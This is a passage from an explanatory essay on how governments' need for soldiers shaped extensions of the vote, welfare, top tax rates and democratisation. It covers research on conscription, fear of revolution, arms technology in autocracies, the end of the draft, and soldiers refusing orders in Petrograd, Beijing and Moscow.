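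The following inequality is a simplification, not Ticchi and Vindigni's own condition, but it shows how large the soldiers' reward has to be. Suppose they decide together whether to fight hard. The effort is worthwhile if

$$\text{(gain in chance of victory)} \times \text{(reward after victory)} \ge \text{cost of effort}$$

If fighting hard raises the chance of victory from 0.4 to 0.7 but leaves each soldier 3 units worse off, the reward for victory must be at least 10 units to make the effort worthwhile, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. The soldiers also have to believe that they will get it. If they think there is only a one-in-four chance that the government will keep its promise, it has to promise 40 units, which makes breaking the promise even more tempting.

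This version leaves out that one soldier among millions hardly affects the result, so he might hold back and let the others win the war. In the full model, he fights because he fears losing his future benefits if his officers catch him holding back. The chance of being caught, multiplied by the value of those benefits, must be at least the cost of his effort. If the chance is 0.3 and the cost is 3, the benefits again have to be worth at least 10.

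The rich could offer to tax themselves after the war and share the money. They would have good reason to pay while another war seemed likely, but in a long peace they would gain by stopping. Soldiers can foresee this, so they may not believe the offer. Giving the poor the vote solves this commitment problem, because they can then set the taxes themselves.

Rulers could also break a wartime promise of the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that rulers cannot change the constitution during a war, so they have to promise the vote first and deliver it later. But they also assume that a new war is most likely soon after the last one. Soldiers whom the rulers had cheated would refuse to fight in it, so the rulers have a strong reason to extend the vote as soon as the first war ends. They then cannot take it back when peace becomes more secure. Rulers therefore have to keep a promise of the vote only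 once, when breaking it would be most dangerous, whereas they have to keep a promise of money every year.

In the model, the rich in a threatened oligarchy extend the vote only if they would lose a moderate amount from defeat and fighting is so hard on soldiers that any believable promise of money would be too small. If the rich would lose little, they offer soldiers nothing. If they would lose a great deal, they can keep political power and offer money instead, because soldiers can trust them to keep paying in peacetime rather than risk an army that refuses to fight.

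This makes the theory harder to test, because nobody has measured how much each ruling class expected to lose. Ticchi and Vindigni infer it from geography. They argue that Germany was so exposed to invasion that its rulers could reward soldiers with welfare, while Britain and the United States, protected by seas, faced an intermediate threat. France is a problem for this argument because it was at least as exposed as Germany after Prussia defeated it in 1871, but it became a parliamentary republic.

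The vote is also less permanent than the model assumes. Black men in the American South gained it after the Civil War, partly because many of them had fought for the Union, but southern states had taken it from most of them by the early twentieth century. Italy and Germany extended the vote after the First World War and were dictatorships within fifteen years. Soldiers therefore could not be certain of keeping the vote, though it may still be harder to cancel than a cash payment, and the argument depends only on that difference.

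### Conscription, war and 47 extensions of the vote

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the link between conscription and the vote worldwide, with data that mostly began in 1817. It treated each country in each year as one observation and left out countries where all men could already vote. In the remaining 1,371 observations, governments extended the vote to new social classes of men 47 times, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985.

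Conscription without war made no clear difference to a country's chance of extending the vote. In countries without conscription, that chance was about 1.5 per cent a year, in war or peace. In countries with it, the chance was 11.9 per cent a year in wartime but only 2.3 per cent in peacetime, which is not significantly different from the rate in countries without it. If these yearly chances stayed constant, a country with conscription would have a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote during a four-year war and a 9 per cent chance during four years of peace.

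These estimates take account of income, economic growth, urbanisation, the share of land in family farms, and government revenue from oil and minerals. The result also held when each country was compared only with itself over time. Conscription did not predict extensions of the vote to women alone. Hardly any country conscripted women, so if it had predicted them, something else would probably have been causing both conscription and the extensions of the vote.

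Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and other kinds of democratisation, such as making the government answer to an elected parliament, even just after a war, when large numbers of armed men were coming home. Conscription did not protect existing democracies either. Argentina had conscription during its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973, although some people expect an army of ordinary citizens to refuse to overthrow an elected government. The team suggests that the attitudes of professional officers matter more, since conscripts would find it hard to organise a refusal.

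The wartime result is the best statistical evidence that military service helped men win the vote. But it depends on 47 events, only some of which happened in countries that had conscript armies and were at war. The data also leave out colonies, because they cover countries only after independence. The test therefore omits evidence against the theory, since millions of men from colonies fought for empires that gave them no vote.

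### Fear of revolution

In *Why Did The West Extend The Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) proposed instead that the rich gave up power because they feared revolution. Their theory centres on the same commitment problem. A frightened ruling class can hand out money today, but the poor cannot make it continue once the danger has passed. The vote gives the poor lasting control over how much the government redistributes.

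Because a government's fear of revolution is hard to measure, Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a proxy. News of an uprising abroad could encourage radicals at home and alarm their rulers, even if nothing else had changed. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king watched revolution spread across central Europe and promised reform before it reached Copenhagen. Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main tests on the 16 largest.

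In twelve western European countries, each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75 per cent, which would turn a 3 per cent chance of reform into about 5 per cent. Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries, as the theory predicts, and less on very unequal ones, where the rich had more to lose from giving poor people the vote.

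Countries with liberal movements might have had both more reform and more contact with revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen tried to rule this out by controlling for changes that affected all of Europe in the same year and for the number of prominent liberal writers in each country, and the result held. It also barely changed when they left out the years after 1913, so the revolutions at the end of the First World War do not explain it.

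They found that being at war was associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the share of men with the vote, but did not clearly predict when major reforms happened. They did not record which countries had conscription, so if Ingesson and colleagues are right that war matters mainly when armies are conscripted, a measure that combines all wars would understate the effect of wars fought by conscripts.

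Ingesson and colleagues thought their results counted against the theory that rulers extended the vote because they feared revolution. They reasoned that frightened rulers would make many kinds of democratic reform, while rulers rewarding soldiers for their service would grant only the vote. This inference is weak. Aidt and Jensen argue that frightened rulers concede as little as they can, and that they are most likely to concede the vote because it is the most visible concession. Rulers often kept an unelected upper house that could block the new voters' demands. Both theories therefore predict extensions of the vote without much other reform.

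Ingesson and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other, but only by asking which reforms conscription predicted and whether those reforms came during wars or just after them. A more direct test would include both conscription and revolutions abroad in the same analysis, which neither team did. The explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because a conscript army can both win a foreign war and overthrow its own government. A ruler who gives soldiers the vote in the middle of a war may be rewarding them for fighting or trying to prevent a revolt.

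### Schools, housing and propaganda

Governments could also motivate soldiers without giving them any political power. Alesina, Reich and Riboni (2020), in *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars*, note that cash becomes less useful as an army grows. If a ruler has one million coins to share after a victory, an army of 10,000 gets 100 coins a man, but an army of a million gets one coin each. Soldiers can all benefit from the same school system or railway, so these can motivate a large army more cheaply.

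Soldiers fight for such benefits only if they expect to lose them in a defeat. In Alesina and colleagues' model, rulers therefore also teach a common language and culture, so that citizens value their own government's services more than a foreign conqueror's. A government too poor to provide good services can instead use propaganda to make its people hate the enemy, which costs the ruling class much less.

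Some of the history is consistent with this. In Europe, defence, courts and police took up about 60 per cent of public spending between 1850 and 1870, but about 30 per cent between 1920 and 1938. In 1917 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, promised public housing and health reforms after the war. In 1942 the Beveridge Report set out a plan for social security, most of which the British government later carried out. Nazi propaganda promised Germans the world's biggest welfare state if they won the Second World War.

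The change in spending does not show that governments provided these services to reward people for fighting, because voters could also have demanded them once they had the vote. The wartime promises are better evidence. These promises matter here because a government that can motivate its soldiers with pensions, schools or hatred has less reason to offer them political power. Qin had similarly motivated its soldiers with land and ranks.

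### Britain, Prussia, Russia and Sweden

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscription, so other causes must explain those reforms. Fear of revolution fits 1832 well. For 1867, *Democracy and International Conflict* (Vesperoni and Wärneryd, 2016) suggests that the rich wanted voters who would support a larger military. Poorer people pay less of the tax for each extra warship, so they should be more willing to vote for one, and rival countries might then give up trying to compete. Benjamin Disraeli, who had steered the 1867 reform through the House of Commons, told a Conservative audience five years later that working people were proud of the empire and wanted to keep it. The speech's date and audience make it weak evidence of his motives in 1867.

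The 1918 reform fits the military explanation much better. Britain introduced conscription in 1916. Two years later, still at war, Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21 and many women over 30, which raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. Men who had served in the war could vote at 19, while many conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. Those two rules are hard to explain except as a reward for service and a punishment for refusing it.

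The timing of the British reform counts against the view, held by some scholars, that fear of Bolshevism led to it. In January 1917, before the first of that year's Russian revolutions, a conference of politicians from the main parties recommended giving nearly all men the vote. Aidt and Jensen date the start of the process to a bill of 1912, two years before the war, which suggests that the war sped up a reform already under way.

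Prussia began its reforms after Napoleon crushed its army in 1806. The government abolished serfdom in 1807, and a law of 1814 made all men liable to serve five years in the army and its reserve and fourteen in a militia. In May 1815, after Napoleon had returned to power in France, the Prussian king promised his subjects a national representative assembly. Napoleon lost at Waterloo the following month, and the king never kept his promise. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, soldiers expect this kind of broken promise, but a recent war should have made the king more likely to keep his word.

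Researchers have used Germany's later history to support two different conclusions. Ingesson and colleagues point out that Germany, after fighting a war with conscripts, let all men over 25 vote for the national parliament from 1871, while Britain, which had no conscription, extended the vote slowly. Ticchi and Vindigni treat Germany as a country that paid its soldiers with welfare and stayed an autocracy. Both descriptions are partly right, because German men could vote but their parliament could not choose the government. Prussia, the largest German state, kept a separate voting system that gave the rich far more weight, and its government dominated the empire.

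The dates do not fit either account perfectly. The Prussian-led North German Confederation gave men the vote in 1867, three years before the war with France, although Prussia had fought Austria in 1866. The welfare laws came between 1883 and 1889, more than ten years after Germany's last major war. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who introduced them, was also trying to win workers away from the socialists, so fear of revolution may explain the laws better than the need for soldiers.

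In 1917 the German emperor promised to reform Prussia's voting system once the war was over. He lost the war and his throne in November 1918, and a revolution brought in equal votes for men and women. Nobody can know whether he would have kept his promise after a victory.

Russia conscripted peasants from the early eighteenth century, about two hundred years before it let them vote for a national parliament. After losing the Crimean War in 1856, the government abolished serfdom in 1861 and made military service universal in 1874. Both reforms were major concessions to the peasants who filled the army, but neither gave them a say in national government. Tsar Nicholas II agreed to an elected parliament with real powers only in October 1905, during a revolution and a general strike, and he changed the voting rules in 1907 to favour landowners.

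In the First World War, Russia called up about 15 million men and offered them no new political rights. All adults gained the vote in 1917, after the tsar fell. Both of Russia's extensions of the vote came with revolutions, and unsuccessful wars contributed mainly by making those revolutions more likely.

Sweden had the highest share of people under arms in Onorato and colleagues' data, 19 per cent in 1632, although many of its soldiers were foreigners. But Sweden fought no wars after 1814, so it is a useful test of whether conscription could win men the vote in peacetime. It introduced universal conscription in 1901, and suffrage campaigners adopted the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". In 1907 parliament agreed to give nearly all men the vote for its lower house, and it confirmed this in 1909. The slogan shows that campaigners thought conscription helped their case, but not that it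 persuaded their opponents.

Elections for Sweden's upper house favoured the wealthy until late 1918, when revolution broke out in Germany. Parliament then agreed to equal votes for men and women. Sweden had stayed out of the war, so the government owed its soldiers nothing for fighting, but it had reason to worry about revolution.

### Women and colonial soldiers

Women gained the vote in many countries around the end of the First World War, and Ticchi and Vindigni treat this as a reward for their work in factories and other jobs that men had left. President Woodrow Wilson made this argument to the US Senate in September 1918, saying that the war could not have been fought without women. Some American campaigners had threatened to reduce their war work if they did not get the vote. The Senate rejected the women's suffrage amendment the day after Wilson's speech and passed it only in June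 1919, seven months after the fighting ended.

Canada linked women's votes to military service more directly. In 1917 its government needed conscripts but faced strong opposition to conscription. It gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21. Ingesson and colleagues regard this as a clear case of exchanging votes for service. The government also used it to add voters who would probably support conscription.

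Elsewhere, the link between women's work and their votes was much weaker. The British reform of 1918 excluded women under 30, although many of the women who made shells and explosives were younger. French women did similar work and did not get the vote until 1944. Women in New Zealand had voted since 1893, and women in Finland since 1906. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, all neutral in the war, gave women the vote between 1913 and 1919. The war probably weakened opposition to women's suffrage in some countries, but it was neither necessary nor enough.

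Colonial soldiers are a harder case for the theory, because they did the fighting themselves. Onorato and colleagues leave colonial troops out of their army figures, so the figures understate how many men Britain and France relied on. More than a million Indians served in the First World War. Most were volunteers, at least officially, so a theory about conscripts may not apply to them. In 1917 the British government promised India gradual progress towards self-government, and a 1919 law gave roughly one man in ten the vote in provincial elections, mainly on the basis of property. That April, British-led troops killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar in Punjab, the province that had supplied the most soldiers.

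A ruler who can draw soldiers from several peoples does not need to satisfy all of them. In terms of Ticchi and Vindigni's model, Indian soldiers had little power to punish Britain for breaking a promise. Britain could recruit elsewhere, and avoiding defeat in Europe did not depend on India alone. The British government also had a separate army at home that it could use against Indians if they rebelled.

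France conscripted two groups of men in West Africa and treated them very differently. People from four towns in Senegal had long had the right to elect a deputy to the French parliament, though their legal status as citizens was in doubt. In 1914 they elected Blaise Diagne, the first Black African to sit there. He supported conscripting the townspeople on the same terms as Frenchmen, and in return France confirmed their citizenship in laws of 1915 and 1916. Men from the rest of French West Africa, who had no deputy, served in much larger numbers but remained subjects without a vote. France made them citizens in 1946 and gave all adults in its African territories the vote in 1956.

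## Weapons that let governments manage with fewer soldiers

If ordinary men won political rights because governments needed them as soldiers, they might lose some of those rights once governments needed fewer soldiers. Governments have since reduced that need in two ways. Autocrats bought weapons that let a small force do the work of a large one, and the better-armed autocracies were less likely to become democracies. Rich democracies stopped conscripting their young men, but those men kept the vote.

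### Better-armed autocracies

In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), Hariri and Wingender recorded when every independent country between 1820 and 2010 adopted 29 repressive technologies in six groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters. These weapons spread from western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, the poorest countries in 2010 had lower incomes per head than the richest had in 1820, but on average they had adopted as many of the weapons as the rich countries had in the 1960s.

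A ruler can import a tank much faster than his country can develop a steel industry. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender point out that western Europe's leading arms makers began as civilian firms. Krupp made steel, for example, and Armstrong made hydraulic machinery. The same industrial growth gave governments better guns and produced a middle class that wanted political rights. Elsewhere, rulers often had the guns before their countries had much of a middle class. Hariri and Wingender call this a coercive imbalance.

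They measure a country's military technology by counting. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, write the score of country *i* in year *t* as

$$I_{it}=\sum_{j} d_{ijt}$$

where *d* is 1 if the country uses technology *j*, or a more advanced one in the same group, and 0 if it does not. A country whose best weapons are the box-magazine rifle, the hand-cranked machine gun and rifled artillery scores 9, because these are the sixth, first and second steps in their groups. Buying its first combat helicopters would raise the score to 10, whether it bought five or five hundred. Hariri and Wingender defend this by noting that armies usually replace old equipment quickly once they adopt something new. That is a better defence for rifles than for helicopters, which many governments can afford only in small numbers.

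The best-armed autocracies are now about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies in any given year than the least-armed, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023). This is a large difference because democratisation is rare. If the least-armed autocracies had a 2 per cent chance each year and the best-armed had 0.7 per cent, 45 per cent of the least-armed would become democracies over thirty years, but only 19 per cent of the best-armed.

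Weapons seem to matter most when people rise against the government. Hariri and Wingender used records of resistance movements since 1900 to compare autocracies whose weapons were more or less advanced than the median, after adjusting for income. In autocracies with less advanced weapons, democratisation was 15 percentage points more likely a year after a movement began than a year before. In those with more advanced weapons, the increase was small and statistically insignificant, and in later years it was close to zero. Since 1816, autocracies with less advanced weapons have become democracies about twice as often as the others. Most of that gap arose before the Second World War and after 1989, so weapons may have made less difference during the Cold War.

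Hariri and Wingender also think that modern weapons made foreign wars less likely to bring political rights, because governments no longer had to offer those rights in return for taxes and conscripts. In a second study, summarised in *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, they found that a coercive imbalance led to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt officials. Countries with this imbalance also invested less in censuses and other statistics. Qin had needed its household register to find taxpayers and soldiers, and a ruler who can manage with fewer of both has less use for such a register.

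The argument about taxes is less convincing than the argument about soldiers. In Hoffman's model of war as a tournament, two equal rivals competing for a prize worth 100 spend a total of 50 whether a unit of force costs 1 or 0.5. If force becomes cheaper, they buy more of it. Cheaper weapons should therefore save a ruler money mainly if he fears his own unarmed subjects most.

Large armies do not seem to have helped the subjects of modern autocrats either. Hariri and Wingender cite a 2012 study by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo, which found that countries with more military personnel per inhabitant were less likely to become democracies. This finding counts against any theory in which a high military participation ratio wins people rights. A ruler can use a large army against his subjects as well as against foreigners, and he is probably safest with both many soldiers and good weapons.

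### Whether the weapons were the cause

A dictator with a firm grip on power may find it easier to buy tanks, and he would be hard to remove even without them. To isolate the effect of weapons, Hariri and Wingender used an instrument, a variable that affects a country's weapons but is otherwise unrelated to its chance of becoming a democracy. Their instrument is the adoption of weapons in other countries, with nearby countries counting for more. Suppose, to simplify, that one country 500 kilometres away has combat helicopters and another, 2,000 kilometres away, does not. The nearer country counts four times as much, so the instrument is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then estimated the effect of weapons using only the differences in countries' weapons that the instrument predicts.

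Many political scientists use instruments of this kind, but Betz, Cook and Hollenbach (2018) argue in *On the Use and Abuse of Spatial Instruments* that such instruments are rarely, if ever, valid. The paper does not discuss Hariri and Wingender's study, but its objections apply to it. A neighbour's weapons might affect a country's politics directly, for example by making invasion more likely and giving the ruler an excuse to suppress opponents. They might also keep the neighbour autocratic, and its example or support could then help autocracy survive in the country. In either case, the instrument would be connected with democracy through something other than the country's own weapons.

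Betz and colleagues also object that influence runs both ways. If Iraq buys jets because Iran has them, Iran may buy more because of Iraq, so Iran's weapons are not independent evidence of why Iraq armed itself. Hariri and Wingender's own finding that states adopt a weapon sooner when a neighbour has it suggests that this happens. Sundquist (2021), in *How to Use Spatial Instruments*, considers this objection overstated. He shows that such an instrument can work if other countries' choices merely stand in for an unmeasured outside cause, which here could be how easily arms dealers from Europe and the United States could reach a region. In the World Bank's *I’m not a fan of leave-one-out/spatial instruments*, the economist David McKenzie accepts that exception but thinks researchers will usually struggle to show that it applies.

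Democracy may also affect weapons. Blum (2020), in *Democracy’s Third Wave and National Defense Spending*, found that countries that became democracies between 1972 and 2013 cut defence spending by about 10 per cent relative to the size of their economies. This doesn't directly undermine Hariri and Wingender's main results, which compare countries while they are still autocracies. But Blum's method relies on democracy spreading from one country to its neighbours. If it does, a neighbour's weapons could affect a country's politics through the neighbour's government, as Betz and colleagues warn.

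Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reproduced the main findings from the original data and code, then ran three more tests. The first reduced the influence of obsolete weapons by changing the weights, so that in 2000 a weapon adopted in 1999 counted a hundred times as much as one adopted in 1900. The estimated effects were similar in size, but some became less statistically significant and the instrument predicted weapons somewhat less strongly.

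They next repeated the analysis many times, each time leaving out one country, decade or region. No single country, decade or region accounted for the results. They also compared members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with the rest of the world, and oil exporters in OPEC with other countries. The differences were not statistically significant, but many of the estimates for countries outside the OECD were imprecise, which is a limitation because the theory is mainly about those countries.

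The last test by Sen and colleagues was less reassuring. Hariri and Wingender had reported that their instrument was unrelated to income per head, trade, wars between states and smaller military disputes, as it should be if it affects democracy only through weapons. Sen and colleagues randomly shuffled the instrument's values 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled version was related to each of these at least as strongly as the real one. This happened once for income, 21 times for wars, and never for trade or disputes. The real instrument therefore seems to be related to all four, and any of them might affect democracy.

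Sen and colleagues call this test limited, because they shuffled the finished instrument instead of rebuilding it from shuffled data, which would have taken about ten days of computing. Neighbouring countries resemble one another in many ways, and shuffling removes that resemblance, so it can make a real geographical pattern look more unusual than it is. The test gives reason to doubt the instrument but does not show that it fails. The link between advanced weapons and fewer democratisations is solid. It is plausible but much less certain that the weapons are the cause.

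### The end of the draft

The United States drafted men almost continuously from 1940 to 1973. Richard Nixon promised to end the draft during his 1968 presidential campaign, amid the unpopular Vietnam War. A commission he appointed reported in 1970 that volunteers could fill the armed forces if the government paid them properly. It regarded conscription as a hidden tax on young men, who had to serve for less pay than they would have accepted voluntarily. The government's power to draft men lapsed in mid-1973. The armed forces shrank from about 3.5 million people in 1968, or 1.8 per cent of the population, to 1.4 million in 2000, or 0.5 per cent.

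Britain had already called up its last conscripts in 1960. Most of western Europe gave up conscription after the Cold War, including France and Spain in 2001 and Germany in 2011. Precision weapons were only part of the reason. The Vietnam War had turned many Americans against the draft, and the Soviet collapse left European governments without an enemy that seemed to require a mass army. Whatever the reason, these governments needed far fewer of their citizens to fight.

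None of these governments took the vote away from the men they stopped conscripting. Americans aged 18 to 20 are the most striking example, because they owed their vote partly to the draft. Campaigners had long argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The draft ended two years later, but the voting age stayed at 18.

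Costa Rica went further. Hariri and Wingender note that it disbanded its army in 1949 and kept only small arms for the police. Its constitution of the same year gave women the vote, and the country has remained a democracy since. Citizens lost the bargaining power that comes from a government's need for soldiers, but the government also lost bargaining power because it had given up most of its means of repression.

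American and European politicians ended conscription partly to win elections, because it was unpopular with voters. The survival of democracy in the United States after the draft ended in 1973 is therefore not strong evidence that people would keep their rights under a ruler who replaced his soldiers so that he could ignore the public's demands.

Democracy has weakened in some countries since they ended conscription, but the timing does not suggest a close connection. Hungary stopped conscripting in 2004, and its government began to weaken the courts and the independent press after 2010. Turkey's government did much the same during those years while still conscripting young men. Turkey's case shows that conscription is not enough to protect a democracy, though neither case shows that it is irrelevant.

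### Why citizens kept their rights

One explanation for why rights survived is that governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. In the OECD countries, average taxes rose from about 25 per cent of national income in 1965 to about 34 per cent in the early 2020s. Governments therefore relied more on their citizens' taxes as they relied less on their military service. If so, rights would be in more danger in a country whose government also stopped needing people to work. No rich democracy has been in that position yet, so the explanation is hard to test.

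Another explanation is that established political institutions are hard to remove. The political scientist Adam Przeworski once said that researchers still did not know "why people with guns obey people without them". Part of the answer may be that a president who wants to cancel an election needs help from officials, judges, officers and members of his party. Each has to judge whether the others will go along, and anyone who joins a failed attempt risks prison. Parties that lose an election also have reason to accept the result if they expect to win a later one. Better weapons are of little use to the president until enough of these people agree to help him.

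Weapons could therefore prevent democracy from arising without being able to destroy it where it already exists. Protesters in an autocracy have to overcome a government that already commands the army, and advanced weapons make this harder. In an established democracy, a would-be dictator has to win control of the army and the administration first. Hariri and Wingender's main results concern only autocracies, and they did not test whether well-armed democracies are more likely to collapse. We also cannot infer from the end of conscription in rich democracies whether poorly armed protesters could still overthrow a dictator.

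Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued in *Modernization* (1997) that growing richer did little to turn dictatorships into democracies but made existing democracies much more likely to survive. They found that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. There have been exceptions since, such as Thailand's military coup in 2014, but the pattern helps explain why rich democracies could end conscription safely. Their experience may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen in poorer or newer democracies.

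Too little time may also have passed for rights to erode. Rulers might take decades to discover that they can ignore people they no longer need, especially while the politicians, judges and officers in charge grew up under the old arrangement. The American draft ended more than fifty years ago, which is long enough to rule out a rapid loss of rights but not a slow one. Germany suspended conscription only about fifteen years ago. As with Hintze's long delay between public duties and public rights, this explanation becomes less persuasive the longer the delay it has to assume.

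Governments may never have stopped needing mass armies entirely. The United States resumed registering young men for a possible draft in 1980. Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2018 and Latvia in 2024, all because they feared Russia. A government that might have to call up its citizens in ten years has some reason to keep their goodwill now. Similarly, rulers in Ticchi and Vindigni's model keep their promises to soldiers only while they expect another war. On this view, we can learn little from the years since 1973 about how a government would behave if it were certain it would never need a mass army again.

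### Taxes on the rich

Citizens could keep the vote and still lose other things that mass armies had helped them win. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that one of these was high taxes on the rich. They followed top tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised these rates most sharply when mobilising large armies for the two world wars.

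Their explanation is about fairness. Conscription forces young men, most of them not rich, to risk their lives, while wealthy people are often too old to serve and may profit from the war. Supporters of higher taxes could therefore argue that the rich should sacrifice something too. In Britain during the First World War, campaigners called for the "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Between 1914 and 1918, the top rate of income tax rose from about 8 per cent to over 50 per cent in Britain, and from 7 per cent to 77 per cent in the United States.

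Scheve and Stasavage argue that the cost of war explains why taxes rose, but not why the rich had to pay so much more of them. They also found that top tax rates rose much less in countries without mass mobilisation in the First World War than in countries that mobilised. This helps to answer the objection that governments taxed the rich because they feared a revolution like Russia's, since neutral countries had reason to fear one too.

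In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), an earlier study of inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000, Scheve and Stasavage found strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised the top rates and little evidence that extending the vote did. This is a problem for the theories of Acemoglu and Robinson and of Ticchi and Vindigni, in which the vote is valuable because it lets the poor tax the rich. Voters can also gain from pensions, schools and other taxes, which a study of top inheritance rates would miss. But if the result is right, a government's need for soldiers gave ordinary people a kind of influence that the vote alone did not.

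Scheve and Stasavage think this influence faded as armies shrank. Without mass conscription, people who wanted to tax the rich could no longer argue that doing so would balance everyone else's sacrifice. The top US income tax rate was 70 per cent when the draft ended and 28 per cent fifteen years later. Britain cut its top rate on earnings from 83 per cent to 40 per cent between 1979 and 1988.

The dates fit this account only loosely. The United States made its first large postwar cut to its top income tax rate, from 91 to 70 per cent, in 1964 and 1965, while it still had the draft and was sending more troops to Vietnam. Scheve and Stasavage count a war as a mass mobilisation only if at least 2 per cent of the population is under arms, and Vietnam fell just short. Britain is harder to explain, because it raised its top rate on earnings to 83 per cent in 1974, fourteen years after it called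 up its last conscripts. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a top rate of over 80 per cent by the late 1970s, although it had conscription.

In the 1970s and 1980s, it also became easier for rich people to move their money abroad, growth slowed, and many economists and politicians came to believe that high tax rates discouraged work and investment. Few people had ever paid the highest rates on much of their income, so cutting those rates changed less than the figures suggest. The evidence that mass war raised taxes on the rich is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the end of mass armies lowered them.

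## When soldiers refused orders

Better weapons let a ruler manage with fewer soldiers, but he still needs those soldiers to obey. A president with combat helicopters depends on pilots to fly them and on colonels to pass on his orders. In Petrograd in 1917, Beijing in 1989, Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024, some soldiers and officers refused orders or stalled. The leaders who gave the orders stayed in power only in Beijing.

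### Backing the winner

Coups offer the best evidence on how officers decide whom to obey. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing coup participants. Singh argues that coups are coordination games, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes as situations where each person has reason to do what everyone else is doing. An officer wants to be on the winning side, and the side that most officers join will win, so he has to guess what the others will do. Singh's account differs from those of other scholars, who had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins.

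Suppose, using invented numbers, that being on the winning side is worth 10 to an officer if the government survives and 6 if the rebels take over, while being on the losing side is worth nothing. If he thinks the rebels will win with probability *p*, he should join them when

$$6p > 10(1-p)$$

or when *p* is above 0.625. If a broadcast convinces all the officers that the rebels have a 70 per cent chance, they will all join and the coup will succeed, although every one of them would have preferred the government. If they had put the chance at 30 per cent, they would all have stayed loyal and the coup would have failed.

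This explains why plotters rush to seize television stations and announce that they have won. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that such claims are usually premature, and that plotters make them to convince unit commanders, whose belief would make them true. It also helps explain why few people die in most coups. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers told Singh that they did not want to sacrifice their men for a lost cause.

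Singh probably underestimates how much officers' own loyalties matter. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, cites the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944. Both sides assumed that soldiers devoted to Hitler would never follow the plotters while he was alive, so the plot collapsed once people knew he had survived. The Strategy Bridge points out that plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the broadcasts but still failed, because loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. Officers may well try to back the winner, but their beliefs about who can win depend partly on what they think their colleagues and soldiers will accept.

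The same reasoning should apply to an order to fire on a crowd, although Singh's data cover only coups. A soldier who refuses alone risks prison or execution, but is fairly safe if thousands of others refuse too. An army may therefore obey an order that most of its soldiers hate, then stop obeying within a day.

### Petrograd and Beijing

In March 1917, strikes and protests over bread spread through Petrograd, then the Russian capital. Tsar Nicholas II, who was away at army headquarters, ordered the local commander to end them. On 11 March soldiers fired on the crowds and killed dozens. Men from the Volynsky regiment, who had done some of the shooting, talked it over that night. The next morning they refused to go out again, killed their captain and went to neighbouring barracks to find support. Without it, they would probably have faced a firing squad. By evening, tens of thousands of soldiers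 had joined them. Many of the garrison's men were new recruits or recovering from wounds, and they dreaded going to the front.

The tsar lost his capital to the mutiny, but he still had millions of men at the front. He gave up the throne on 15 March, after his senior generals advised him to. Their loss of confidence mattered as much as the soldiers' refusal, though without the mutiny they would have had little reason to abandon him that week.

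The first important refusal in Beijing in May 1989 came from General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based near the capital. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square to demand political reform, and Xu refused his superiors' order to send troops into the city to enforce martial law. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) introduces a transcript of his March 1990 trial. Xu told the court that the students were mixed in with the general public, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Newser's *Secret Trial Video Shows General Who Balked Over Tiananmen* (2025) reports that he also feared bloodshed and did not want to become "a sinner in history".

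His refusal did not change the outcome. The government replaced him and sent his army to Beijing. Crowds blocked the first convoys on 20 May, and the soldiers withdrew. The leaders then gathered troops from many parts of China, so they no longer depended on any one commander. On the night of 3 June these troops, including the 38th, shot their way into the city centre and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Singh's theory can explain why so few officers followed Xu, since they could see that most of their colleagues were obeying, but not why Xu refused when he had no reason to think he was joining the winning side.

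### Moscow and Seoul

In August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency while their allies held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday villa. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and civilians surrounded it to protect him. Sebestyen (2026) writes in *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* that the army's refusal to fire on these civilians guaranteed the plot's failure.

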